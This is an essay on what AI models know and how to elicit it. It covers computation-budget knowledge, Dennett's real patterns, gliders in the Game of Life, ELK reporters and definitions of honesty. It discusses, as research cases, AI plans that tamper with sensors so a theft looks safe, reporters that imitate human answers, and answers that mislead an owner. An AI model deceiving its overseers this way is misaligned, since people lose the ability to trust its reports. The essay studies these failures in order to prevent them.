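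$$F(x,y,z) = \big(u^3z + y^2u(4+3xy),\;\; y + 3xu^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\big).$$

Its determinant is $-2$ everywhere, but it sends both $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so it has no inverse. For the second point, the last coordinate of the output is $2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$.

Finding the map is harder. Its three polynomials have degree seven in three variables, so each has up to 120 coefficients, and there are 360 to choose. The determinant is constant only if the 1,329 coefficients of its non-constant terms are all zero. Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would find such a map. Even if each of the 360 coefficients could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about $10^{172}$ maps to try, and the actual map needs larger coefficients.

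Tao describes a route to the map that mathematicians found later and that is easier to understand. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a cubic usually splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, so three inputs can share an output. This route shows that someone could reach the map through ideas instead of blind search, though it doesn't reveal how Fable's work led there.

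It is hard to find a sense in which Fable believed in the counterexample beforehand. Shortly after the discovery, Cook (2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*) asked Claude a question that mentioned the counterexample, and Claude replied that none existed and that the problem was still open. Cook may have been using a different Claude model, so this is only indirect evidence about Fable. But a model that gives this answer doesn't have a dispositional belief that the conjecture is false, unless something is blocking the disposition. On Schwitzgebel's account, it has many of the dispositions that go with believing the problem is open, including something like surprise at being told otherwise.

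Fable was disposed to believe the result in some circumstances, since its work led to the map. A disposition to accept the map after being given it and checking it would be much weaker. Many people with a computer have that weaker disposition, but nobody would say they had known the counterexample for years.

Budget-relative knowledge distinguishes checking a counterexample from finding one. Any procedure that can multiply polynomials can check a given map with little computation. Finding the map takes more, and no realistic budget is enough for a procedure that tries maps at random. One can say that the result was within Fable's reach given the work it actually did, but there is no reason to think it was within reach of a single forward pass.

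### A proof that took 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down was a long-standing problem with a $1 million prize. OpenAI proved that it can. Even if a fluid starts at rest and only a smooth force acts on it, its speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Turning the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes part would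 cost about $6.5 million.

OpenAI started without a settled answer from the model. It assigned some agents to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so the proof may have drawn on information that wasn't in the model's weights. OpenAI's researchers moved agents from other problems to this one, gave them the system's solution to a related problem about the Euler equations, and combined useful ideas from separate groups. Partway through, they replaced the model with a version that had received more training.

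The model may also have drawn on unpublished work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working together on closely related problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had taken up a direction it learned of from the pair's work, and whether private material from Codex, its coding tool, had played a role. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the unpublished work. It thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products probably didn't help improve its models, but it can't rule this out. If the data did help, the model may have started with part of the route to the result, which is still much less than knowing the result itself.

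On the dispositional account, the original model didn't believe the theorem. It may not even have been disposed to believe it, because the proof came from a large system of agents, documents, software and people. Similarly, if a university department proves a theorem in June, it doesn't follow that each member was disposed to believe it in January.

The budget account's definition assumes fixed data and a fixed procedure, but OpenAI changed both during the run. If the stored internet counts as part of the data, and the researchers' instructions and the later model count as part of the procedure, the whole system could reach the theorem with a budget of about 130 billion tokens. Saying that the first model knew the theorem would be misleading because it leaves out these additions.

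No one could have worked out the necessary computation budget beforehand, either. In October OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems, but Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Fortnow doesn't expect a person or a machine to prove P ≠ NP in his lifetime, while Aaronson feels that a proof is not far off. If some current model would find a proof with enough computation, it knows the result relative to that budget, but at present nobody can use that knowledge or tell whether the model has it.

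## Whether a fine-grained simulation knows the high-level facts it implies

The vault predictor's six facts mention a diamond, a bag and a van. Suppose a different predictor instead records the element, position and velocity of every atom in and around the vault, and forecasts the camera footage by following the atoms and the light that bounces off them. It has no variable for diamonds, bags, vans or guards, but its state still determines where the diamond is, because a diamond is a crystal of carbon in which each atom bonds to four others. On the coarse-grained view of content, it therefore believes that the diamond is in the bag, even though nothing inside it represents either object.

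Anyone would have to find the diamond, the bag and the van among the atoms before they could take the four steps to infer the theft. This is much harder for some high-level facts than for others.

### Dennett's Martians

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, discussed a similar case that he credited to the philosopher Robert Nozick. In it, Martians are such good physicists that they can predict the human world particle by particle. On Wall Street they see only particles, not brokers or orders, but they can forecast days ahead the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average.

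People usually predict each other by assuming that others have beliefs and desires and act sensibly on them. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*, and he held that anything whose behaviour it reliably predicts is a believer. Martians who could predict our behaviour from physics alone would not need it. Nozick objected that, on Dennett's account, people would then be believers only in the eyes of observers with limited intelligence.

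Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't group these movements together miss a real pattern.

He also imagined a Martian and a human competing to predict what happens after a phone call. A woman says, "You're coming home early?", asks the caller to pick up some wine, and tells him to drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that someone will get out with a bottle. This looks like magic to the Martian, who can make the same prediction only by calculating everything that happens on the way, including the braking that prevents a crash five miles from the house.

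Dennett admitted that this contest has a flaw. A Martian who competes against a human already treats that human as having beliefs, and could hardly fail to notice that other humans have them too. Disguising the human as a Martian would fix the story, but Dennett thought that any beings who theorise and communicate must at least see themselves as believers. That argument doesn't apply to the atom-level predictor, which only forecasts sensor readings and could lack the concept of belief.

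The stockbroker's order resembles the last step of the theft. An owner could authorise the diamond's removal by signing a form, sending a message or nodding to a guard. These acts have almost nothing in common at the level of atoms, and each counts as an authorisation mostly because of how people treat it. A simulation could therefore make it easy to find the diamond but very hard to tell whether anyone had stolen it.

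If the Martians can predict everything and still miss the pattern, then predicting everything isn't enough to know about the pattern. One could object that they could discover it by simulating the broker making many different movements and seeing that the market reacts the same way each time. But that only gives them a way to find out, and they would need a reason to try it.

### When a pattern is real

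Dennett (1991) proposed in *Real Patterns* that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone can find that description. His example is a picture of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of 90. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, a much shorter description is enough, and a list of exceptions can cover a few wrong dots.

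How much the pattern shortens the description depends on the amount of noise and the choice of code. A position among 900 takes about 10 bits to specify, so nine wrong dots add only 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing them one by one takes about 2,250 bits, more than the 900 needed to send the whole picture. An efficient code needs only about 730, so the pattern is still real by Dennett's test. If half the dots are wrong at random, no code can be expected to shorten the description.

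A short message can also depend on a long codebook. Someone could send the single letter "F" to stand for the picture, but the receiver would need to know which picture it meant. Dennett pointed out that a system with names for all possible 900-dot pictures would need names up to 900 bits long, so it would save nothing in general.

Diamonds are strong candidates for real patterns under this test. A one-carat diamond contains about $10^{22}$ carbon atoms, and a description of the crystal and its outline is far shorter than a list of the atoms' positions. The test is less helpful for deciding what a reporter should say, because the same data usually contain many real patterns. Dennett described two people who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both get rich, and Dennett saw no need to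 decide which of them has the right pattern.

Some philosophers want a stricter standard. By Dennett's account, Jerry Fodor would count beliefs as real only if the pattern also appeared as structures in the brain. James McAllister raised a related difficulty when he asked how anyone can tell which of the many patterns in scientific data are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. The computer scientist John McCarthy took a more relaxed view in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He thought that concepts such as belief make sense only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to demand a definition that works in every possible state of the world. The same is arguably true of "diamond", since a stone with a chipped corner is still a diamond, but no exact number of missing atoms turns it into dust.

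Dennett's test is of limited use for the predictor, mainly because it concerns the data and not whoever has them. His patterns exist even if nobody notices them. The test can therefore show that the simulation contains a diamond for a reporter to find, but not that the predictor has found it.

### Gliders in the Game of Life

Both Dennett and Christiano and colleagues used John Conway's *Game of Life* to make such questions precise. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and each with eight neighbours. At every step, all the cells change together according to three rules:

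1. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
2. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
3. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

Some arrangements never change, such as four live cells in a square. The *glider* has five live cells and goes through four shapes, then returns to its original shape one cell further along a diagonal. The cells themselves don't move, but only switch on or off. *The Existence of Software* compares this to a scoreboard, where a pattern of light can travel although the bulbs stay in place.

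In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues imagined a predictor that knows these rules and works with complete histories of the grid. It starts with a probability for each possible history, discards the histories that conflict with what human observers have seen, and uses the rest to forecast. The observers see only how many cells are alive in large areas, and they explain the changing counts with a list of objects. One of these, called D, has a count of five and moves diagonally. If a D is at (4, 10) at time 30, the observers expect it at (5, 11) at time 34.

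D is the glider, although the observers don't know what it looks like. The direct translator converts "D" into the glider's pattern of cells and looks for that pattern in each history to which the predictor still assigns nonzero probability. If the remaining histories have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two contain a glider at the right place and time, the translator reports a D there with probability 0.8. The human simulator instead converts each history into counts and gives the answer an observer would infer from them. Five live cells in another arrangement give the same count as a glider, so the human simulator could report a D where there is none.

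The translator needs little computation to find a glider. A glider has four shapes and can travel in four directions, which gives 16 patterns, each small enough to fit in a square of three by three cells. A frame of 1,000 by 1,000 cells contains nearly a million such squares, so a complete scan takes about 16 million comparisons. Checking that the surrounding cells are dead adds a little more. An ordinary computer could do this in well under a second.

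Christiano and colleagues worried about larger objects. The translator must store and check an object's cells, so its work grows in proportion to the object's size, while the observers' rules for how the object behaves may grow much more slowly. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine in Life would take about $10^{13}$ cells. An observer could describe it as "a machine that copies itself", but a translator would need its blueprint. If training favours simple or fast reporters, it may then favour the human simulator. Diamonds are an easier case than people or vans because a crystal's structure repeats, so a translator can recognise a huge diamond from the arrangement of a few atoms.

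A search for diamonds could also skip most of the atoms. Checking all $10^{22}$ atoms of a one-carat stone at a billion per second would take about 300,000 years. But the stone is about 4 millimetres across, so one could check points a millimetre apart. A room of 100 cubic metres has about $10^{11}$ such points, and checking them at the same speed would take about 100 seconds.

### Facts that no search can find

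Scanning the grid is enough only for facts about a single frame. Other questions about the grid take far more work to answer, even though the current frame and the rules also determine the answers.

| Question about a frame of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, with dead cells all around it | Work needed |
|---|---|
| Does it contain a glider? | About 16 million comparisons |
| Where will the glider at (4, 10) be in 400 steps, if nothing gets in its way? | One division and two additions, giving (104, 110) |
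| Will every cell be dead after 1,000 steps? | At most about 4 billion cell updates |
| Will every cell ever be dead? | No general method exists |

Some patterns make the last question easy. In a diagonal line of ten live cells, each end cell has only one live neighbour and dies, so the line shrinks by two cells at every step and disappears after five steps. A square of four live cells never dies if nothing disturbs it.

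No procedure can tell, for every pattern in the Game of Life, whether it eventually dies out. This is because one can build a computer inside the game, with gliders carrying its signals, and Dennett describes the proof that such a computer could run any program. One can also design it to destroy itself completely if its program finishes. A procedure that could tell whether any pattern dies out could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Running the simulation for long enough will reveal that a pattern dies out if it does, but otherwise the simulation could run forever without settling the question.

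This result requires an infinite grid. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible frames, so it must eventually repeat one. A computer could in principle run the grid until that happens, but in the worst case no real computer could run it for long enough. A logically omniscient predictor would still have to know the answer.

### Finding an object by what it explains

The translator in Christiano and colleagues' example already has a list of which cell patterns correspond to which objects. The observers don't have this list, just as the owner of a vault doesn't have a list of which numbers in a network correspond to diamonds. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues developed ELK, published *Finding gliders in the game of life*, which describes a way to locate an object without knowing what it is made of.

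Scientists watch two sensors, A and B, on cells 25 diagonal steps apart. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens 0.1% of the time. If the two were independent, A would fire and B would fire 100 time steps later about 0.0001% of the time, but this happens 0.01% of the time. They suspect that some object travels from A to B, and call it a glider. They then train a model to predict the sensors, and it happens to work by simulating the grid from a starting state in which each cell has a 10% chance of being alive.

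The next step is to find out why the model's forecasts contain so many of these delayed pairs. A glider heading from A to B can start in any of four shapes, each of which needs five particular cells to be alive. The probability is therefore about

$$4 \times 0.1^5 = 0.00004 = 0.004\%.$$

If nothing gets in its way, the glider moves one cell every four steps and covers the 25 cells in exactly 100 steps. This rough argument predicts 40 times as many pairs as chance would produce. It also provides a way to detect a glider in any particular pair, by checking that the five cells appeared and their path stayed clear.

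An "acorn", a small pattern that grows explosively, might also occasionally set off both sensors, which complicates the method. The proposed remedy is to look for any explanation that accounts for nearly all of the usual correlation, perhaps 99.9%, but not for the new case. If one exists, the new case may not be a glider. An explanation that leaves out acorns still accounts for almost all of the correlation, so the method would flag a case where an acorn set off both sensors.

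The same test also flags some real gliders, such as those from a "glider gun", a pattern that emits gliders one after another. If the original explanation includes gliders appearing by chance at the start, it doesn't cover gliders from a gun. The Alignment Research Center hopes to solve this by identifying the latest common cause of the two sensors firing, which would be the glider's journey rather than its origin, but isn't sure this will work. The test could also end up flagging everything, because any new case has some unusual property, and one could always restrict the explanation to cases without it.

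This method and a search for patterns can classify the same object differently. The Alignment Research Center concludes that an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry wouldn't count as a strawberry, because its properties occur together for an unusual reason. By the same reasoning, a perfect copy of the diamond wouldn't be the diamond, but a search for carbon crystals would accept it. An owner trying to recover the original stone would want the copy rejected, but a buyer of industrial diamonds might not care.

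The theft is harder to find this way because the method starts from a correlation in the forecasts, and no forecast for that night depends on whether anyone stole the diamond. On other nights, thefts might explain why alarms and worried entries in the guard log tend to occur together, and the method could then identify the predictor's computations on those nights.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies finding sufficiently specific explanations as the likely main technical risk of the approach. In the Game of Life, a person can find the explanation by thinking about the rules, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent for a model with trillions of weights.

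### Unlimited decoding

If a simulation can be read in any way at all, one can find almost any fact in almost any object. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made an argument of this kind in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose a machine goes through the states A, B, A, B. Over the same period, a rock passes through four slightly different physical states, $r_1$ to $r_4$. If we define "A" for the rock as "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and "B" as "$r_2$ or $r_4$", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple type.

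In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers replied that the definitions fit only what actually happened. A real computer would also have behaved correctly if it had started in another state or received another input. Chalmers showed that requiring this isn't enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet the requirement for any machine that takes no input. He therefore also required that separate parts of the computation correspond to separate parts of the object. A rock is very unlikely to satisfy this for a complicated computation.

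One could misuse a rock in the vault's garden in the same way. If its exact temperature at midnight is different on each of 1,000 nights, a table that matches each temperature with "stolen" or "not stolen" can be right about every night, but only if its writer already knows the answers. The table is useless on night 1,001. The glider scan, by contrast, needs one nine-cell pattern, the rules, and instructions for rotating and reflecting the pattern, and it works on frames nobody has seen before. As Dennett's codebook shows, information read out of an object isn't in the object if it is really in the code.

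Limiting the decoder's length is not enough, because a short program given only the atoms' starting positions could simulate the whole night itself. As with inference budgets, both storage and time need a limit.

Mathematical logic has a version of the argument that applies directly to ELK. If we treat a human's answers as a list of sentences and the parts of the predictor as things those sentences could be about, training a reporter resembles searching for an interpretation that makes the sentences true. For example, if the human answers "the diamond is in the case" and "the egg is in the fridge", and the predictor represents all four things, a scrambled reporter could use "diamond" for the egg, "egg" for the diamond, "case" for the fridge and "fridge" for the case, and both sentences would still be true.

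More sentences help only if the reporter can't reinterpret them too. Adding "the diamond is harder than the egg" doesn't constrain the reporter if it can take "harder" to mean "softer". The problem is general, because Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has some interpretation that makes all of them true. A reporter could therefore work out what a human would say and then choose meanings, among the predictor's many parts, that made it true. Everything it said would be true under those meanings, but its owner would learn no more from it than from the human simulator.

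Richer connections to the world leave less room for arbitrary interpretations. Dennett's example is a thermostat. If someone attached it to different equipment, its internal states could just as well concern the water level in a tank. If one gives it eyes, facts about geography and the job of buying fuel, it becomes much harder to find another environment in which the same internal organisation would work. Dennett also noted that one can describe a lectern as believing it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. The description fits, but whoever gives it already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the beliefs to match.

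One could also try to derive the translation instead of choosing it. Physicists can show that general relativity gives nearly the same results as Newton's theory under everyday conditions, and from this they can work out which quantities in the two theories correspond. With enough computing power, one might similarly show that the predictor's model agrees with ordinary human physics when nothing strange is happening, and so find what in the model corresponds to a diamond. This would suit a predictor that tracks atoms by consistent laws, but it would be much harder for one that mixes several models or relies on rules of thumb without any underlying physics.

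### Whether trained models simulate at all

Experiments suggest that real predictors can predict physical systems very well without representing the quantities physicists use to explain them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

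The researchers then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They fine-tuned the model to predict forces, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, but it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on larger sets of solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, all wrong, and three didn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

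Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves usually proposed legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often made mistakes, but its incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Like the vault predictor, it had recovered enough for its original training task.

Fine-tuning doesn't directly measure what a model contains, because a model might compute forces and still fail to connect them with the new task. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) therefore looked inside the orbit model and found a more basic problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the model a separate symbol for each, so it started with no information that neighbouring bins were close together. Its learned map of space was still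 rough after training, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86, and a model can't work out forces that depend on distance if it doesn't represent distances accurately.

Liu and colleagues trained new models on exact coordinates, adding noise to keep small errors from building up. What these models represented depended on how much of the past they received as input.

| Past positions available | How well a simple probe reads the force | How well a simple probe reads the shape of the orbit |
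|---|---|---|
| 2 | $R^2 \approx 0.999$ | $R^2 \approx 0.9$ |
| 100 | $R^2 \approx 0.9$ | $R^2 \approx 0.998$ |

Given 100 of a planet's positions, a model can fit an ellipse to the path, roughly as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. Given two, it has to compute the planet's acceleration, as Newton would. Every planet in these simulations orbits the same sun, so its position determines the gravitational pull on it. The force therefore follows from what both kinds of model receive, but only the kind given two positions represents it precisely. The kind given 100 makes better forecasts over many steps, so accurate forecasting alone doesn't lead a model to represent forces.

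These probes don't test whether the models use the force. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have to know what to look for, which would be a serious problem in an unfamiliar domain, where nobody could say in advance which high-level quantity to probe for.

Weather models are the closest existing systems to the atom-level predictor. They forecast temperature, wind and pressure at points around the globe, with no output labelled "storm". In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) examined one such model, GraphCast, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They checked whether any single feature indicated a particular weather event.

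They found features for tropical cyclones and weaker ones for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. One atmospheric river feature responded strongly to the Pineapple Express, which affects the western United States. They found no feature for atmospheric blocking, in which a large pressure system stays in place and diverts the usual weather flow. The best candidate had an F1 score of 0.1, where 1 means catching every event with no false alarms.

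A cyclone feature could summarise low pressure and strong winds already in the input. To help check what training contributes, MacMillan and Ouellette also applied their method to a version of GraphCast with random weights. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) examines 3,589 features and compares how the leading ones relate to a storm at the time of the input and six hours later. A feature that matched the later storm better would more likely be part of the model's forecast than a summary of its input.

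The failure to find a feature for blocking is weak evidence that GraphCast doesn't represent it. Meteorologists usually require a block to last for several days, while GraphCast makes each forecast from two snapshots six hours apart, so a single forward pass may not contain enough information to identify one. The method may also look for the wrong kind of feature. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) points out that higher pressure doesn't simply mean more blocking, and proposes a sparse autoencoder that can learn a different curved response for each feature. Such an autoencoder might find events that simpler ones miss. But a more flexible autoencoder is also more likely to construct the event itself from pressure and wind, as the five-number probe did with the theft.

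## Whether elicitation must cover consequences the predictor never computed

A reporter that translates only the facts the predictor has computed would never reveal the theft to the vault's owner. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what ELK requires a reporter to reveal and what the owner needs the answers for.

### The criteria for knowledge

For Christiano and colleagues, a reporter fails if it gives one answer when the system unambiguously "knows" that another is better. They listed seven features of a case that together strongly suggest a system knew a better answer than the one it gave, but they didn't define knowledge. Several of the features refer to the *loss*, the measure of a network's errors that training reduces. The table applies all seven to two questions about the night in the vault.

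| Feature | Is the stone in the case at 02:15 the diamond? | Has someone stolen the diamond? |
|---|---|---|
| The question is clearly about something in the world | Yes | Yes |
| The competing answers are very different | Yes | Yes |
| The thing has observable effects that people roughly understand | Yes, glass looks duller | Usually, but nobody discovers this theft before 06:00 |
| The system understands how people use the words | The story doesn't specify | The story doesn't specify |
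| The best forecast depends on the answer | Yes | Only through the six facts |
| Something in the computation tracks the answer, and this tracking lowers the loss | Yes | No |
| Because of that tracking, the loss on this input is lower than if the other answer were right | Yes | No |

The fact about the glass copy passes the last two tests because the predictor uses it. If the real diamond had been in the case at 02:15, the camera would have shown a brighter stone, and the forecast of a dull one would have been slightly wrong. The other five facts also improve forecasts, so they pass too.

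If there had been no theft, one of its premises would have been false. For example, if the owner had authorised the removal, the guards would have logged it, and the forecast of an empty log would have been wrong. But the predictor gets the log right because it represents F6, the missing authorisation, not because it represents a theft. The five-number probe can detect the theft by adding up activations, but each activation lowers the loss by tracking its own premise, and adding them up wouldn't improve any forecast.

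Christiano later gave a shorter version in a discussion with Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, in which a model knows the value of X only when it behaves differently depending on X to get a lower loss. The model doesn't have to know that its behaviour depends on X. On this account, too, the predictor knows the six facts but not the theft.

None of this proves that the predictor is ignorant of the theft. Christiano conceded that the shorter version isn't well defined, and Christiano and colleagues didn't offer their seven features as necessary conditions for knowledge. They also allowed that a case might have all seven without the system really knowing. The features are meant for finding clear failures of proposed training methods, and a reporter that overlooks the theft isn't a clear failure. They left debatable cases for later because a method that failed only in those cases would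 already be major progress. That is a sensible way to organise research, but a method that met this standard could still leave an owner unaware of a theft.

### Why the owner might need more

The argument for covering uncomputed consequences starts from how the vault chooses its actions:

1. The vault chooses plans by how their predicted results look, including what the reporter answers about them.
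2. Whether a plan does harm depends on what would actually happen, not on what the predictor has derived.
3. Some harms follow by easy steps from facts that the predictor has computed, although it never took those steps.
4. A reporter limited to computed facts won't reveal these harms.
5. The vault can therefore choose a harmful plan even though its own predictor had computed everything needed for a warning.

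Premise 1 describes the design, and premise 2 is hard to dispute. Premise 3 is an empirical claim. The experiments on two-hop questions make it plausible, since language models often fail to combine two facts they have learned separately.

When plans are selected because they look safe, even rare omissions by the reporter are dangerous. Christiano and colleagues give invented figures for a vault under attack. Among action sequences with a certain innocent-looking property, 1% really protect the diamond, and 49% tamper with the sensors so that it appears safe. If the vault picks at random from the sequences that look safe, it loses the diamond about 98% of the time. If a reporter exposed nine in ten of these losses and missed the rest because the predictor never derived them, the vault would still lose the diamond about 83% of the time, because so few of the remaining plans work. If the reporter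 missed only one loss in ten thousand, the figure would fall below 0.5%.

When a plan involves deception, the predictor probably omits little, because keeping up a false appearance takes work and the forecast depends on that work. Christiano and colleagues therefore concentrate on "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions about why a scene looks normal. In one of their examples, someone replaces a chair with an identical one at 7:05 pm. The answer that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it would be plainly wrong. The reporter doesn't have to explain the swap, and could even attribute the resemblance to chance, as long as it doesn't give the ordinary explanation.

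On the night of the theft, narrow elicitation would give the owner reason to investigate. The owner could ask whether the stone in the case at 06:00 is the one that was there at midnight, and F3 is enough to answer no. The owner still wouldn't know whether this was a theft, because someone might have put a display copy in the case while the diamond was away for cleaning.

It would do worse if the theft required no deception. Suppose the diamond sits in a closed box, and the cameras show only the outside. The predictor computes that the diamond is the only thing in the box, that a cleaner takes out the only thing in the box, and that the cleaner's pocket bulges afterwards. Nobody has to fake anything, because a closed box looks the same full or empty. The predictor never computes that the box is empty, although that follows in one step from what it does compute.

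The same could happen with much higher stakes. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI systems building a factory in Tanzania, and people who can't tell whether it will make tiny drones designed to kill everyone. A predictor might model every machine in the factory and forecast every delivery without working out what the products are for.

The argument establishes only that something has to make these inferences before the vault acts, not that the reporter has to. Christiano and colleagues suggest that two AI systems could debate a decision in front of a person, supporting their claims with answers elicited from the predictor. The debaters would then make the inferences from premises supplied by the reporter.

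### What a reporter can't cover

Every set of facts has infinitely many consequences, so no reporter could list them all. This is a problem for a thought logger, but less so for a reporter that answers questions, because it only has to consider the consequences that someone asks about.

A more serious problem is that some consequences are too hard to derive. Christiano and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message, whose original text an AI system might be unable to recover in any reasonable time. Suppose the gate camera records such a message on a phone in van 7. To forecast the next frame, the predictor only has to copy the symbols. With some kinds of encryption, only one original text is consistent with the symbols and a published key, so that text follows from facts the predictor could easily have. A reporter required to cover every consequence would have to break the encryption.

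The same symbols might be easy to explain if the predictor had to forecast the encrypted message before the driver typed it. To do so, it may need to predict what the driver will write and then encrypt that. It would then have computed the original text because doing so lowers the loss, and a direct translator should be able to report it.

Covering every consequence would also break the problem's limits on computation. Christiano and colleagues want a system that can answer questions to take about as long to run, and about as much computation to train, as one that can't. Christiano told Demski that the use criterion offers some hope here. If a predictor knows only what it uses to lower its loss, a reporter may need to be no more complex than the relevant part of the predictor, plus some amount that depends on human concepts. This bound would not hold if the reporter also had to cover uncomputed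 consequences, because the predictor doesn't restrict how long their derivations can be.

Another objection is that failing to derive something is ignorance, not dishonesty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating something one believes to be false, and incompetence as stating a falsehood that one has assessed as true. By these definitions, "nobody has stolen the diamond" is neither dishonest nor incompetent if the predictor never assessed whether a theft occurred. But the owner would reasonably infer from that answer that the system had considered theft and ruled it out. The objection therefore doesn't excuse a reporter that gives this answer, though it does excuse one that answers "unknown", which wouldn't mislead the owner in this way.

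Such cases are hard for tests of honesty, which compare a system's answers with its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) looks for beliefs that stay consistent across related questions, and finds that larger models pass its consistency checks more often. But consistency alone can't show whether a system had the belief before the questions, because a system that worked out the theft afresh each time it was asked would also be consistent.

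The two sides partly answer different questions, because a reporter that answers "unknown" may be honest but of little use for guarding a diamond.

### Confidence along a chain

The vault story treats the six facts as certain, but a real predictor would have some doubt about each. If the five premises of the theft are independent and each has probability 0.95, the probability that all of them are true is

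$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

If the predictor assigns 95% probability to each of twenty independent premises, the probability that all of them are true is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. With fourteen premises, it is already below one half. For the probability of all twenty to reach 90%, the predictor would have to assign each about 99.5%. A reporter could therefore follow a long chain of individually sensible steps and report a conclusion that doesn't deserve belief.

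These figures depend on the premises being independent. If all twenty are either true or false together, depending on whether one particular camera is faulty, the probability that all are true stays at 0.95. If no two are ever false at once, that probability could be zero.

The conclusion can also be more probable than the chain that leads to it. Someone might have stolen the diamond in van 8, which would make the conclusion true even though the argument about van 7 is wrong. If a second, independent chain of twenty premises also implied a theft, the probability that at least one chain was sound would be about 0.59.

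An uncertain consequence should still be reported, with its probability. If stopping the van costs $1,000 and would save a diamond worth $1 million, it is worth doing whenever the chance of theft is above 0.1%. A 36% chance is far above that threshold, so the owner would want to hear about it, although reporting the diamond as "stolen" would be a mistake.

### Honesty for a perfect reasoner

Friedl and colleagues count an agent's best guess as its honest answer, so when the probability of theft is 0.36, the honest answer to "Has someone stolen the diamond?" is "no."

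The answer can also depend on how someone divides the possibilities. Suppose the predictor's model gives a probability of 0.36 that the diamond is in the case, 0.32 that it is in van 7 and 0.32 that it is in van 8. An honest agent would answer "in the case" if asked where the diamond is, but "no" if asked whether it is in the case, because the probability that it is somewhere else is 0.64.

Friedl and colleagues treat a question as asking for the agent's best guess, partly because language models usually make plain assertions. They recognise that a question can also ask for the agent's credence, an average value, or something the agent believes outright. A system that guards something valuable would do better to state its credence.

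A deeper difficulty is that the definition assumes logical omniscience, as one of Friedl and colleagues' own examples, the discovery of Neptune, shows. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it in 1846. An astronomer could have had the same data, the right mechanics and a model that allowed for another planet, but not have done the calculation. The model would already make a certain position most probable, so only that position would count as an honest answer. "I haven't worked it out" wouldn't count, because an answer has to give a value.

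They also remark that honesty, unlike truthfulness, is always attainable, even for agents with limited knowledge. This is right when an agent lacks information, since it can always report its best guess, but not when it lacks computation. A model with 300 yes-or-no variables has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible combinations of values. Many such models allow exact inference without going through every combination, but Christiano and colleagues think it implausible that exact inference would be feasible for a realistic model of the world.

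Friedl and colleagues use a football referee to explain how an honest answer can be false. In one case, the referee has bad information, because linesmen who are right 99% of the time make a rare mistake and the referee repeats it. In another, the linesmen are perfect, but the referee has a bad model of them, wrongly suspects them of taking bribes, and overrules them. Suppose instead that a referee has accurate reports and a correct model but doesn't put the reports together in time, and calls an offside player onside. Most people would call that an honest mistake, but it is dishonest under the definition, because the referee's own model makes "offside" more probable. The vault predictor is in the same position.

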